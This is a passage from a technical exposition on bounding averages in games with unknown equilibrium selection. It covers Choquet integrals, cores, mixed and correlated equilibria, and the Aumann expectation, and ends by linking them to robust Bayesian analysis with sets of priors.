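The capacity for all towns is the average of these single-town capacities, ν = E[ν_u]. For a given f, the layer formula only multiplies capacities by fixed heights and adds them, so the integral of an average of capacities is the average of the integrals. Barnett and Ding list this among the integral's properties. It follows that

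∫ f dν = E[M(u)].

The Choquet integral is thus an ordinary expected value after all, but of the worst equilibrium value in each town. Grouping towns by their prediction sets turns this into a sum over masses:

∫ f dν = sum of m(K) × (smallest value of f on K).

In the entry game, that is

0.31(4) + 0.31(2) + 0.09(5) + 0.04(0) + 0.25(2) = 2.81.

The upper average uses the largest value on each set, so the last term becomes 0.25(4) and the total is 3.31. *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral* gives the formula with minima for any belief function.

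In a town with unobservables u, any selection rule π gives an average of Σ π(y | u) f(y) over the equilibria y. Each f(y) is at least M(u), so this average is too. The average over all towns is therefore at least E[M(u)] under any rule. A rule that always picks an equilibrium with the smallest f, breaking ties in a fixed order, gives exactly E[M(u)]. In the entry game, this worst-case rule gives every contested town to firm 2, and the best-case rule gives them all to firm 1. A rule that tosses a weighted coin in each town to decide which of the two to follow can produce any average in between.

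The last step concerns the core. Let p be any distribution in it, and compute the expected value of f under p by layers:

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) p(f ≥ x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) p(f ≥ xₙ).

All the heights are positive, and p(f ≥ xᵢ) is at least ν(f ≥ xᵢ) by the definition of the core. The expected value is therefore at least ∫ f dν. The worst-case rule produces a distribution in the core that has exactly this expected value. So all of these numbers are equal:

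∫ f dν = E[M(u)] = smallest average under any selection rule = smallest expected value of f in the core.

Applying the result to −f gives the corresponding statement for ν*, with largest in place of smallest.

This gives another proof that every distribution in the core comes from some selection rule. The distributions that come from rules form a closed convex set, so for any p outside the set, some function f has a lower average under p than under any distribution in the set. That average is below ∫ f dν, so p cannot be in the core.

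### What the formula saves

Finding the lowest average directly means searching over all selection rules, or over all distributions in the core. *Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) notes, for sets of probabilities in general, that the definition of a lower expected value seems to require optimisation over a possibly infinite-dimensional space, but that Choquet integration gives a simpler formula in certain cases.

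In a finite game, we compute the Choquet integral by sorting the outcomes by f and finding the capacity of each set of outcomes where f is at least a given value. Welfare in the entry game requires three capacities. With ten potential entrants, there are 1,024 outcomes and 2^1,024 possible events, but the integral requires at most 1,023 capacities. Each capacity may still be hard to compute, because it is the probability that all the equilibria of a ten-firm game lie in a particular set.

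The range also limits average welfare across many towns. Maccheroni and Marinacci prove a law of large numbers for capacities, under which long-run averages lie, with probability one, between the lower and upper Choquet integrals. For games, this follows from the ordinary law of large numbers. Welfare in each town lies between the values of its worst and best equilibria, and if costs are independent across towns, the averages of these two values approach 2.81 and 3.31. Average welfare can then fall outside the range only by amounts that shrink to zero as the number of towns grows.

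The running average of welfare need not settle within the range, however. Suppose that contested towns favour firm 1 in the first 10 towns, firm 2 in the next 100, firm 1 in the next 1,000, and so on. The running average then keeps swinging between about 2.86 and 3.26. An analyst who saw only one of these stretches might conclude that welfare had a stable average.

### Capacities that do not come from a game

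For any 2-monotone capacity, even one that no game produces, the Choquet integral is the smallest expected value in the core, so this part of the result is more general than the part about equilibria. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (Kaido and Zhang, 2025) uses the corresponding result for the largest expected value and credits it to Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986).

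The weights from the rearranged layer formula are the corner of the core reached by adding the outcomes in order from the highest f to the lowest. The expected value of f at that corner is the Choquet integral, and by the layer inequality, no point in the core gives a lower one.

Take the earlier example of a 2-monotone capacity that no game could produce, which gives 0.15 to any one outcome, 0.40 to any two and 0.65 to any three. With the same four welfare values, the integral is

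2(0.65) + 2(0.40) + 1(0.15) = 2.25.

The distribution with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, from the lowest welfare to the highest, is in the core and has this average. The sum over masses is also 2.25, but only because the set of the three best outcomes has a mass of −0.10 and contributes −0.20. Because this mass is negative, the sum is no longer an average of worst cases over towns. *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral* shows that for any capacity the integral is a difference between minima of ordinary integrals.

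### Games with infinitely many outcomes

If firms choose prices or quantities, there are infinitely many outcomes, and a town may have no worst equilibrium. Two groups of results cover this case, one on the distributions that selection rules can produce and one on the averages.

Artstein (1983), in *Distributions of random sets and random selections*, characterises the distributions by a system of inequalities, which he likens to the marriage problem. In that problem, each person in one group has a list of acceptable partners in another group, and everyone in the first group can marry at once if every k of them have at least k acceptable partners among them. Similarly, take 100 towns in the proportions of the entry game and ask whether firm 1 could enter alone in 45 of them, firm 2 alone in 42, both firms in 9 and neither in 4. The outcome (1,0) must occur in 45 towns, and it is an equilibrium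 in 56. The outcome (0,1) must occur in 42, and it is also an equilibrium in 56. Together they must occur in 87 towns, and exactly 87 have at least one of them as an equilibrium. The remaining inequalities also hold, so some selection rule produces these numbers.

In general, a distribution p comes from a selection rule exactly when p(C) is no greater than ν*(C) for every closed set C. The result holds when the prediction sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded) and the outcomes form a complete separable metric space, which covers prices, quantities and lists of them. *Selectionable distributions for a random set* (1990) extends the result to spaces that may be neither metric nor separable. Artstein also shows that the set of possible distributions is convex and compact and depends continuously on the distribution of the random set. A small enough change in how often each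 prediction set occurs therefore changes the set of possible outcome distributions only slightly.

For averages, the main result is in *Random correspondences as bundles of random variables* (Castaldo and Marinacci, 2001), which they later developed in a 2004 paper with Fabio Maccheroni. Under the same conditions on the prediction sets and the outcome space, if f is bounded and measurable, then

∫ f dν = greatest lower bound of the averages of f over all selections.

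A selection here picks one outcome for each u, without randomizing. Some selection attains the bound if f has a smallest value on every compact set, as continuous functions and functions with finitely many values do.

Without that property, there may be no worst selection. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium in every town, and let f(y) = y, except that f(0) = 1. The average of f can be arbitrarily close to 0 under some selections, but it is never 0 because f is positive everywhere. The Choquet integral is still 0. This hardly matters for prediction, since the range is the same apart from its endpoint.

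Castaldo and Marinacci also ask whether definite selections can produce every average between the lowest and highest. They can, except possibly at the endpoints, if the distribution of u has no atoms, meaning that no single value of u has positive probability. The costs in the entry game have no atoms, so a cutoff can replace a coin flip. If firm 1 gets a contested town whenever its cost is below 0.55, it gets half of them, and average welfare is 3.06. If instead every town had costs of exactly 0.5 and 0.6, a definite rule that treated identical towns identically could give an average of 2 or 4 but not 3.

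Even without atoms, definite selections may not produce every distribution in the core. In Castaldo and Marinacci's example, u is a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction set is {0, u}. Suppose u is uniform. Tossing a fair coin in every game to choose between 0 and u puts probability one half on 0 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. Definite selections can only approximate this distribution, by switching between 0 and u over finer and finer intervals. Castaldo and Marinacci prove that the core consists of the distributions that definite selections produce, together with all their mixtures and limits.

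The requirement that f be bounded is more of a problem in economics. Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, notes that welfare, profits and surplus often violate a related condition, integrable boundedness, which the sharp results from random-set theory require. Equilibrium often limits a hidden variable on only one side. For example, a firm's entry implies that entering was worthwhile, but it puts no upper limit on how much the firm gained.

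### When the bounds of a sum are the sum of the bounds

An ordinary expected value is additive, so the expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts. The Choquet integral has this property only for some pairs of functions. Two functions f and g are comonotone if they never rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders, or in symbols, if

(f(y) − f(z)) (g(y) − g(z)) ≥ 0

for all outcomes y and z. For such functions,

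∫ (f + g) dν = ∫ f dν + ∫ g dν.

Suppose firm 1 also pays the town a fee worth 1 whenever it enters. The fee is comonotone with welfare, because welfare is higher in both outcomes where firm 1 enters than in either outcome where it stays out. The fee alone has a lower average of 0.40. With the fee included, the four welfare values become 0, 2, 5 and 6, and the lower average is 2(0.96) + 3(0.40) + 1(0.09) = 3.21, which equals the 2.81 without the fee plus the fee's 0.40.

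The sum works because the selection rule that favours firm 2 is worst for both functions. Something similar holds for all comonotone functions. The sets of outcomes where f or g reaches a given level form a chain, each set lying inside the next. Castaldo and Marinacci prove that for any finite chain of events, a single selection gives every event in the chain its lowest possible probability.

Schmeidler considers rules that assign a number to each bounded function and vary continuously with the function. He shows that such a rule is a Choquet integral exactly when it is additive for comonotone functions. The corresponding set function assigns to each event the rule's value for the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere.

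The entries of firms 1 and 2 are not comonotone because they rank (1,0) and (0,1) in opposite orders. The bounds for each firm and for the number of entrants are as follows.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that firm 1 enters | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Probability that firm 2 enters | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Expected number of entrants | 1.05 | 1.05 |

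Whichever capacity one uses, at least one firm enters with probability 0.96 and both enter with probability 0.09, so the layer formula gives 0.96 + 0.09 = 1.05 entrants, as before.

An average of 0.80 entrants would require both firms to stay out of every contested town. No selection rule can produce this, because one of them always enters. Each firm's lower bound of 0.40 is correct on its own, but the two bounds come from different selection rules. The upper bounds have the opposite problem, because an average of 1.30 would require both firms to enter every contested town.

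Adding up the bounds for the parts gives a range that always contains the true range but can be much wider. In any town, the smallest value of f + g is at least the smallest value of f plus the smallest value of g, and averaging over towns preserves this inequality. The planner's welfare, for example, is 4 if firm 1 enters, plus 2 if firm 2 enters, minus 1 if both do. The lower bounds on these three terms are 1.60, 0.80 and −0.09, and the upper bounds are 2.60, 1.30 and −0.09. Adding them gives a range from 2.31 to 3.81, three times as wide as the true range from 2.81 to 3.31.

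The lower bounds for f and g sum to the lower bound for f + g exactly when, in almost every town, some equilibrium is worst for both functions. Functions that are not comonotone can meet this condition. For example, let f be 1 if neither firm enters and g be 1 if both do, with each function 0 otherwise. They rank (0,0) and (1,1) in opposite orders, but no town has both outcomes as equilibria. Their lower bounds are 0.04 and 0.09, and the lower bound for f + g is 0.13. Bounds also add up in some games with strategic complements, where a single equilibrium has the lowest action for every player.

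Wang observes that earlier analyses of new policies often bound each player's choice probability and do not consider the aggregate outcome, which a social planner cares about. A reader given only the published bounds of 0.40 to 0.65 for each firm could not tell that the expected number of entrants is exactly 1.05. To bound a total, an analyst has to compute the total at each outcome first and then integrate it once.

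The bounds can be added across separate towns, because the worst equilibrium in one town does not rule out the worst in another. If the planner is responsible for 200 towns, expected total welfare is between 562 and 662.

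## Where the Choquet bounds are too wide or undefined

The proof that the Choquet integral is the lowest average assumes that every equilibrium is a definite outcome, that the selection rule can be anything, and that every game has an equilibrium. If firms randomise, or if the selection rule is restricted, the Choquet bounds still contain the true range but may be much wider than it. If some games have no equilibrium, the lower bound can exceed the upper one.

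### Firms that randomise

The cost table for the entry game includes only pure equilibria. In a town where both costs are 0.55, there is also a third, mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability 0.5. If firm 2 does so, firm 1's revenue from entering is 0.8 half the time and 0.3 half the time. The average is 0.55, which equals firm 1's cost, so firm 1 is indifferent between entering and staying out. By the same reasoning, firm 2 is indifferent when firm 1 enters with probability 0.5. Each of the four outcomes has probability 0.25 in this equilibrium.

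The expected number of entrants in this equilibrium is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It is also 1 in both pure equilibria, so it is 1 under every selection rule.

The layer formula requires a capacity. The natural choice assigns each event the lowest probability that any equilibrium gives it, and its conjugate assigns the highest.

| Event | Only firm 1 enters | Only firm 2 enters | Mixed equilibrium | Lowest | Highest |
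|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one entrant | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two entrants | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Choquet integrals of the number of entrants are then 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, although the true answer is exactly 1.

The 0.75 in the lower sum comes from the mixed equilibrium and the 0 comes from the pure ones. The layers add up correctly when all equilibria are pure, because one selection can then give every event in a chain its lowest probability at once, but here no equilibrium gives both layers their lowest probability.

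The core has the same problem. The distribution with probability 0.75 on (1,0) and 0.25 on (0,0) is in the core because it gives every event at least its lowest equilibrium probability. It has an average of 0.75 entrants, but no selection rule can produce it. (0,0) occurs only when the firms randomise, and (1,1) is then equally likely, so every attainable distribution gives the two outcomes the same probability. Lower bounds on the probabilities of events cannot impose this equality.

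The capacity is a belief function, with mass 0.5 on {(1,0), (0,1)}, 0.25 on that pair plus (1,1), and 0.25 on that pair plus (0,0). A population of towns with these prediction sets and only pure equilibria could have an average anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25. The single town with a mixed equilibrium has the same capacity as that population.

The town with costs of 0.55 meets a published condition for an exact core, but its core contains distributions that no selection rule can produce. Galichon and Henry state that the core is still exact when the highest event probabilities in each game satisfy the 2-monotone inequality with its sign reversed, and that one mixed equilibrium alongside any number of pure ones is enough for this.

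Bounds on single events are not affected, because some equilibrium attains the lowest probability of any given event. The Choquet bounds on averages also remain valid, by the layer-by-layer comparison used earlier for the core. Molinari calls a set of parameter values an "outer region" if it contains all the possible ones and perhaps others, and notes that such a region is sometimes enough to answer a practical question.

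The error is smaller for the entry game as a whole. In a contested town with other costs, firm 1 enters with probability (0.8 − c₂)/0.5 in the mixed equilibrium, and firm 2 enters with probability (0.8 − c₁)/0.5. These two probabilities are independent and uniform on 0 to 1 over the central square, which gives the following averages for all towns.

| Expected number of entrants | Lowest | Highest |
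|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibria only | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| Mixed equilibria allowed, true range | 1.008 | 1.092 |
| Mixed equilibria allowed, Choquet integrals | 0.988 | 1.113 |

Allowing firms to randomise makes the number of entrants depend on equilibrium selection. The Choquet range is then one and a half times as wide as the true range.

### Averaging over sets of distributions

The repair is to treat each equilibrium as a probability distribution over outcomes. Let Q(u) be the set of these distributions when the unobservables are u. A pure equilibrium contributes a distribution with all its weight on one outcome. The lowest average is then

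E[ smallest value of Σ q(y) f(y) over all q in Q(u) ],

where the sum runs over outcomes y. The earlier proof carries over, with distributions in place of outcomes. In the town with costs of 0.55, all three distributions have an average of 1 entrant, so the formula gives 1. If all equilibria are pure, it reduces to the earlier average of worst cases.

This is still a Choquet integral, but the capacity now applies to sets of distributions rather than sets of outcomes, and the integrand is the expected value of f under each distribution. The Choquet integral therefore still equals the lowest average under randomisation. The mistake was to reduce each equilibrium to a list of event probabilities and take the minimum for each event separately.

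Kline and Tamer build this into their definitions. For a game with known payoffs, their method has four steps:

1. A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, assigns a set of distributions over actions to each possible set of payoffs.
2. Because the selection rule may mix equilibria, they add all mixtures of these distributions (the convex hull).
3. They choose an outcome of interest, which may depend on the payoffs as well as on the distribution.
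4. They find its smallest and largest attainable values for each set of payoffs, and average each over the distribution of payoffs.

In their two-state example, the first state has probability P and a mixed equilibrium in which the firms enter with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Both firms enter in the second state. The lowest expected number of entrants is then P × min(1, p₁ + p₂) + 2(1 − P), and the highest is the same expression with max in place of min.

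The mixtures in the second step don't change the bounds on an ordinary average, since an average over a mixture always lies between the averages of its parts, but they can change the bounds on other quantities. Suppose a regulator wants the two firms to be equally likely to enter and measures the gap between their entry probabilities. In a town with only the two pure equilibria, the gap is 1 in each, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss reduces it to 0.

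Letting the outcome depend on payoffs makes it possible to predict profits. In the mixed equilibrium of a contested town, each firm's expected profit is zero because it is indifferent between entering and staying out. Average total profit in contested towns can therefore range from 0 to 0.333. If firms played only pure equilibria, it would be at least 0.167.

Kline and Tamer prove that these predictions are sharp. A distribution of the outcome of interest is possible exactly when the probability it gives to each compact set K is at most the probability that some attainable value lies in K. This is Artstein's condition applied to attainable values instead of actions.

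### The Aumann expectation

One can also describe all the attainable distributions at once, using the Aumann expectation of Q. This is the set of all averages over u that result from picking one distribution from Q(u) for every u. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, show that it contains exactly the outcome distributions that the model allows. It is convex if the distribution of u has no atoms, but in a single town with fixed costs, one has to add the mixtures explicitly.

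Computing this set directly is often impractical, so they use its support function. The support function of a set of distributions gives, for any list of weights on the outcomes, the largest weighted sum that any distribution in the set achieves. An outcome function f is just such a list of weights. For the count of entrants, the weights on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The support function of the Aumann expectation at f is therefore the highest average of f. The result that makes the method work is

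highest average of f = E[ largest value of Σ q(y) f(y) over all q in Q(u) ].

The analyst can find the maximum in each town and average these maxima without constructing the Aumann expectation. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) exchanges the maximum and the average in the same way outside games, for sets of probabilities updated on evidence.

A closed convex set is determined by its support function, so a distribution is attainable exactly when, for every function f, its average of f is no greater than the highest average that equilibrium selection can produce. With pure equilibria, it is enough to check functions that are 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere, which give the core's inequalities. With four outcomes there are at most 14 of them. When players can randomise, more functions must be checked. In the town with costs of 0.55, the distribution with 0.75 on (1,0) and 0.25 on (0,0) satisfies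 all 14 inequalities but fails when f is minus the number of entrants, because its average of −0.75 is above the maximum of −1.

Beresteanu and colleagues point out that in a two-firm entry game with continuous unobservables, the Aumann expectation has infinitely many corners, so no finite list of linear inequalities can describe it. Checking whether a distribution lies in the set is still manageable, because it means maximising a concave function over a ball.

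In simulations of 360 versions of a two-firm entry game, the full method, with the extra inequalities, reduced the size of the set of possible payoff parameters by 20 to 97 per cent compared with bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes. The firms played the mixed equilibrium in at least a quarter of contested cases in every version, so the gains could be smaller where firms rarely randomise. Some of the gain may also come from events with several outcomes, which the core would have included.

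### Whether to count mixed equilibria

These problems disappear if firms never randomise, which is a reasonable assumption in many markets. In the mixed equilibrium for the town with costs of 0.55, both firms enter a quarter of the time, and each then loses 0.25. Another quarter of the time neither enters, though either could have made 0.25 alone. Firms that can see each other's choices and change their own would not stay in either position.

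*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) builds a solution concept on this idea. It requires that no player want to change their action after seeing what everyone else did. If the players know all the payoffs, only pure equilibria meet this requirement. The concept suits hamburger restaurants that have faced each other across a road for years, if changing course costs little relative to long-run profits. It is less suited to one-off decisions such as sealed bids or simultaneous investments that are hard to reverse.

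Kline and Tamer instead argue for correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. It is easier to compute and includes every mixture of Nash equilibria, but it can also include much more. In the town with costs of 0.55, a mediator could draw (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) with probability one third each. A firm told to stay out would then think its rival equally likely to be in or out, and could not gain by entering. The expected number of entrants is 2/3. Replacing (0,0) with (1,1) gives 4/3. The range from 2/3 to 4/3 is wider than the faulty Choquet range, but some correlated equilibrium produces every value in it.

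The choice of equilibrium concept can greatly change the estimates. When Koh estimated an entry game between McDonald's and Burger King, the set of possible parameters under the no-regret requirement had at most 5 per cent of the volume of the set under a version of correlated equilibrium for players with private information.

### Outcome functions that depend on costs

From here on, we again assume that firms play only pure equilibria, and we consider only the contested towns, where either firm could enter alone. Both firms' costs are then uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.8. A regulator wants to know the average cost of the firm that enters.

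The regulator's f is c₁ if firm 1 enters and c₂ if firm 2 does, so it depends on u as well as on the outcome. A capacity on outcomes alone cannot handle this, because it does not record which costs go with which outcome. The capacity has to apply to sets of pairs (u, y):

ν(A) = probability that (u, y) is in A for every y in G(u).

The layer formula then works as before. The entrant's cost is certain to be at least t only if both firms' costs are at least t, which has probability ((0.8 − t)/0.5)² for t between 0.3 and 0.8. Adding up the layers gives a lower bound of 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.467. The entrant's cost could be at least t if either firm's cost is, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.3 + 2(0.5)/3 = 0.633. These bounds are the entrant's average cost when the selection rule always picks the lower-cost firm and when it always picks the higher-cost firm, respectively.

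Now suppose the selection rule cannot depend on costs, so firm 1 gets a contested town with some fixed probability s. Both firms have an average cost of 0.55, so the entrant's average cost is 0.55s + 0.55(1 − s) = 0.55. The range is now a single number, even though the regulator still knows nothing about s.

The Choquet integral does not capture this because it takes the minimum inside the average, town by town, which is valid only if the rule can differ from town to town. With a restricted rule, the analyst has to average first and then minimise over the rules the restriction allows, which here means minimising over the single number s.

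A partial restriction on equilibrium selection narrows the bounds without reducing them to a single value. For example, if the cheaper firm is always at least as likely to get the town as the more expensive one, the entrant's average cost lies between 0.467 and 0.55.

The same restriction does not narrow the bounds when f depends only on the outcome. The worst selection rule for such an f picks the outcome with the smallest f in each prediction set, so it makes the same choice for all costs that lead to that set. The probability that firm 1 enters is between 0.40 and 0.65 over all towns, whether or not selection may depend on costs within the central square.

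### Which restrictions are defensible

Selection probably depends on costs, because the firms know their costs and it would be odd if their expectations of each other ignored them. A firm with low costs may be quicker to buy a site, or more willing to announce its plans early. This makes it questionable to assume that selection does not depend on costs, though the assumption is simple and can have a large effect.

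Beresteanu and colleagues leave selection completely free because economic theory often doesn't specify its form. Their selection rule may depend on the unobservables even among markets that look identical to the analyst. Acerenza, Martinez-Iriarte and colleagues (2024) do the same for experiments in *Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference*. They study a programme in Kenya that offered husbands and wives vouchers for bank accounts. If each spouse copies the other, both opening an account and neither opening one are equilibria. Acerenza and colleagues let the choice between equilibria vary with the vouchers and correlate with how an account would affect each spouse's income. This seems right, since a couple that expects a large benefit from two accounts has a reason to open both.

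They also show that letting couples choose between equilibria at random does not widen the bounds, because a population in which every couple tosses a coin has the same distribution of outcomes as one in which half the couples always choose one equilibrium and half always choose the other.

Independence is easier to defend when the analyst knows how the choice was made. If a town awards its only licence by lottery, the winner's identity does not depend on the firms' costs. Independence is harder to defend if the town favours the older firm. Although the firms' ages were fixed long ago, experience may have lowered the older firm's costs.

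Another defensible restriction is that selection cannot depend on what the players do not know. Suppose the regulator cares about the noise each firm would cause, and neither firm knows anything about it. If noise is also independent of everything the firms do know, selection cannot respond to it, and the average noise from the entrant is a weighted average of the two firms' mean noise levels. An analyst who adds noise to u and leaves selection free will get too wide a range, because this allows selection to favor the noisier firm even though neither firm knows which one that is.

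Restrictions can also produce nonconvex sets of distributions, which is why Beresteanu and colleagues exclude them from their method. Suppose two contested towns settle independently, and firm 1 has the same unknown probability s of winning each. The chance that different firms win is 2s(1 − s), which is at most 0.5. With free selection it could be 1. As s varies, the distribution over pairs of winners traces a curve, and mixtures of two points on the curve generally lie off it. For example, no value of s makes firm 1 win both towns half the time and firm 2 win both the other half. The lack of convexity matters to an analyst who wants to know whether a particular distribution could have arisen, but it does not affect the lowest or highest average of a given f, which is the same for a set as for its mixtures.

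### Games with no pure equilibrium

Suppose firm 2 is now a café and firm 1 is a cinema. The cinema's revenue is still 0.8 alone and 0.3 beside the café, which draws away its snack sales. The café's revenue is 0.3 alone and 0.8 beside the cinema. When both firms' costs are between 0.3 and 0.8, the cinema wants to enter only if the café stays out, and the café wants to enter only if the cinema enters. Whatever the outcome, one of them wants to change its action, so there is no pure equilibrium.

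G(u) is empty in some towns, which have a total probability of 0.25. In the other towns, G(u) contains exactly one outcome. Across all towns, the probability is 0.24 for (1,1), 0.16 for (1,0), 0.21 for (0,1) and 0.14 for (0,0).

The towns with no equilibrium count towards ν for every event, even the empty one, so ν is not a capacity. For the event that the cinema enters, the formula for ν gives a lower bound of 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is above the upper bound of 0.40 from the formula for ν*. The towns with no equilibrium don't count towards ν*, because an empty set contains no outcome in which the cinema enters.

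Games with no pure-strategy equilibrium are not rare. Kline and Tamer describe an entry game with an odd number of firms arranged in a circle, where each firm wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out. With three firms, if firm 1 enters, then firm 2 must be out, so firm 3 must be in, so firm 1 must be out, which is a contradiction. If firm 1 stays out, the same reasoning implies that it must enter. Kline and Tamer also warn that a policy change can leave a game without a pure-strategy equilibrium when it had one before.

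There are several ways to respond, and they give different predictions for the cinema.

| Treatment of towns with no pure equilibrium | Probability that the cinema enters |
|---|---|
| Leave them out and rescale | 0.533 |
| Use the mixed equilibrium | 0.525 |
| Allow any outcome | 0.40 to 0.65 |

Leaving the towns out makes ν a capacity again, but the predictions then don't cover what happens in those towns. A subsidy could also change which towns are left out, so the predictions before and after it would describe different populations.

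Acerenza and colleagues instead assume that every household has a pure equilibrium. This is better when the game's structure supports the assumption. Galichon and Henry note that supermodular games, the standard class with strategic complements, always have a pure equilibrium. Kline and Tamer cite a result that entry games with linear payoffs also have one if the firms affect each other equally. For other games, Koh recommends checking case by case and shows that a linear program can do this quickly. In the cinema game the check would fail, and the analyst would have to change the payoffs or use another solution concept.

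Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. The contested cinema towns have only one, in which the cinema enters with probability (c₂ − 0.3)/0.5. This averages 0.5, so the prediction is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525. Correlated equilibrium gives the same number here. This precision depends entirely on the two firms randomising with exactly the right probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a business like a café.

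The last row treats G(u) as the set of all four outcomes in these towns, so the ordinary Choquet integral applies again. One justification is rationalizability, a solution concept that Kline and Tamer also allow. It requires only that players be rational and know that the others are, and it rules out no outcomes in the contested cinema towns. But using it everywhere would make other predictions less precise. In the original entry game, it would also allow every outcome in the central square, and the prediction of exactly 1.05 entrants would widen to a range from 0.80 to 1.30.

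A compromise is to keep pure equilibria where they exist and allow any outcome where they do not. This fits markets in which firms keep adjusting to each other. In a contested cinema town, the cinema opens, the café follows, the cinema closes and then the café closes too. The analyst may find the town at any point in this cycle and, without knowing how long each stage lasts, cannot justify a range narrower than 0.40 to 0.65.

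## The same mathematics in Bayesian analysis with many priors

Statisticians get ranges of the same kind when an answer depends on something they cannot learn from their data. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a population would vote yes in a referendum, but a fifth of the population does not answer the survey. Let φ be the share of yes voters among those who answer. For simplicity, suppose φ can only be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

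A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the analyst's opinion before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of φ by its likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that value is true, and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior. If the pollster starts by treating the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as equally likely, and 17 of 34 respondents say yes, this result is about half as likely if φ is 0.4 or 0.6 as if φ is 0.5. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

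The share of yes in the whole population is

η = 0.8φ + 0.2r,

where r is the share of yes among the people who do not answer. The respondents' answers are equally probable whatever r is, so Bayes' rule never changes the pollster's opinion about r at a given φ. If the pollster assumes that non-respondents resemble respondents, the posterior mean of η (its average under the posterior) is 0.50. Assuming that they would all vote no gives 0.40, and assuming that they would all vote yes gives 0.60. More respondents would not show which assumption is right.

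Robust Bayesian analysis reports the range of posterior answers over a set of priors. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people can state a set of priors more easily than a single one, as Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) recall in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*. In 1976 Gary Chamberlain and Edward Leamer found the range of regression estimates when the prior variance could take many values, and in 2000 Chamberlain used sets of priors to choose an investment portfolio. Wasserman (1990) made the link with capacities in *Prior Envelopes Based on Belief Functions*, using belief functions to generate sets of priors and then bounding the posterior probabilities.

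People who use sets of priors disagree about what the sets represent. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two views. James Berger held that every problem has an ideal, precise prior, and that an analyst who cannot identify it can approximate it by trying several plausible priors. Peter Walley replied that an analyst who knows only upper and lower probabilities has no good reason to single out one prior, or a few, between them.

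### Separating what data can revise from what they cannot

The pollster has a clear opinion about φ, which the data improve, and perhaps no opinion at all about r. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, built a general method for this situation. In the survey it works as follows:

1. The pollster separates φ, which the distribution of the data reveals, from r, which it does not.
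2. For each φ, the pollster finds the identified set, meaning all the values of η that are compatible with it. Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, this set runs from 0.8φ to 0.8φ + 0.2.
3. The pollster chooses one prior for φ and updates it with the data.
4. The pollster admits every conditional prior, that is, every distribution of η given φ that puts all its weight on the identified set.

After the third step, the pollster has this table.

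| φ | Posterior probability | Identified set for η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.48 to 0.68 |

If π(A | φ) is the probability that a conditional prior gives to an event A, then

posterior probability of A = E[ π(A | φ) ],

where the expectation is over the posterior of φ. The data affect the right-hand side only through that posterior, and π is the same before and after the survey.

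Let A be the event that the population share is at most 0.55. The pollster minimizes the posterior probability of A by choosing a conditional prior that puts all its weight above 0.55 wherever the identified set allows this. The set for φ = 0.4 ends at 0.52, so every conditional prior gives A probability 1 there. The other two sets extend above 0.55, so some conditional prior gives A probability 0 for each of them. The lowest posterior probability of A is therefore 0.25. The highest is 1, because all three sets contain values below 0.55.

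Giacomini and Kitagawa use this argument to prove the general result:

lowest posterior probability of A = posterior probability that the identified set lies inside A,

highest posterior probability of A = posterior probability that the identified set contains a point of A.

These are the formulas for ν and ν* in a game, with the posterior of φ in place of the distribution of u. They require the identified set to be closed and nonempty, much as ν requires every game to have an equilibrium. Every probability between the two bounds is also the posterior probability under some conditional prior.

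The lowest posterior mean comes from a conditional prior that always puts its weight on the bottom of the identified set, and it equals 0.25(0.32) + 0.5(0.40) + 0.25(0.48) = 0.40. The layer formula gives the same number. The share is certain to be at least 0.32, it is at least 0.40 with lower probability 0.75, and it is at least 0.48 with lower probability 0.25, so

∫ η dν = 0.32 + 0.08(0.75) + 0.08(0.25) = 0.40.

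For the upper average, the layers start at 0.52 and the sum is 0.60.

Giacomini and colleagues give two conditions under which a set of posteriors yields a range of posterior means whose endpoints are Choquet integrals. The lower probability must be 2-monotone, and the set of posteriors must be its whole core. Both conditions hold when the analyst admits every conditional prior. The lower probability is then a belief function, which is always 2-monotone, and Artstein's theorem on selections implies that the set of posteriors is the whole core.

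### Matching the terms

Each part of the Bayesian problem has a counterpart in the theory of games with unknown equilibrium selection.

| Bayesian analysis | In the survey | In a game |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter that data reveal, φ | Share of yes among respondents | Unobservables, u |
| Posterior of φ | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 | Distribution of u |
| Identified set | 0.8φ to 0.8φ + 0.2 | Prediction set, G(u) |
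| Conditional prior | Opinion about non-respondents at each φ | Selection rule |
| Set of posteriors | All opinions about η after the survey | Core |
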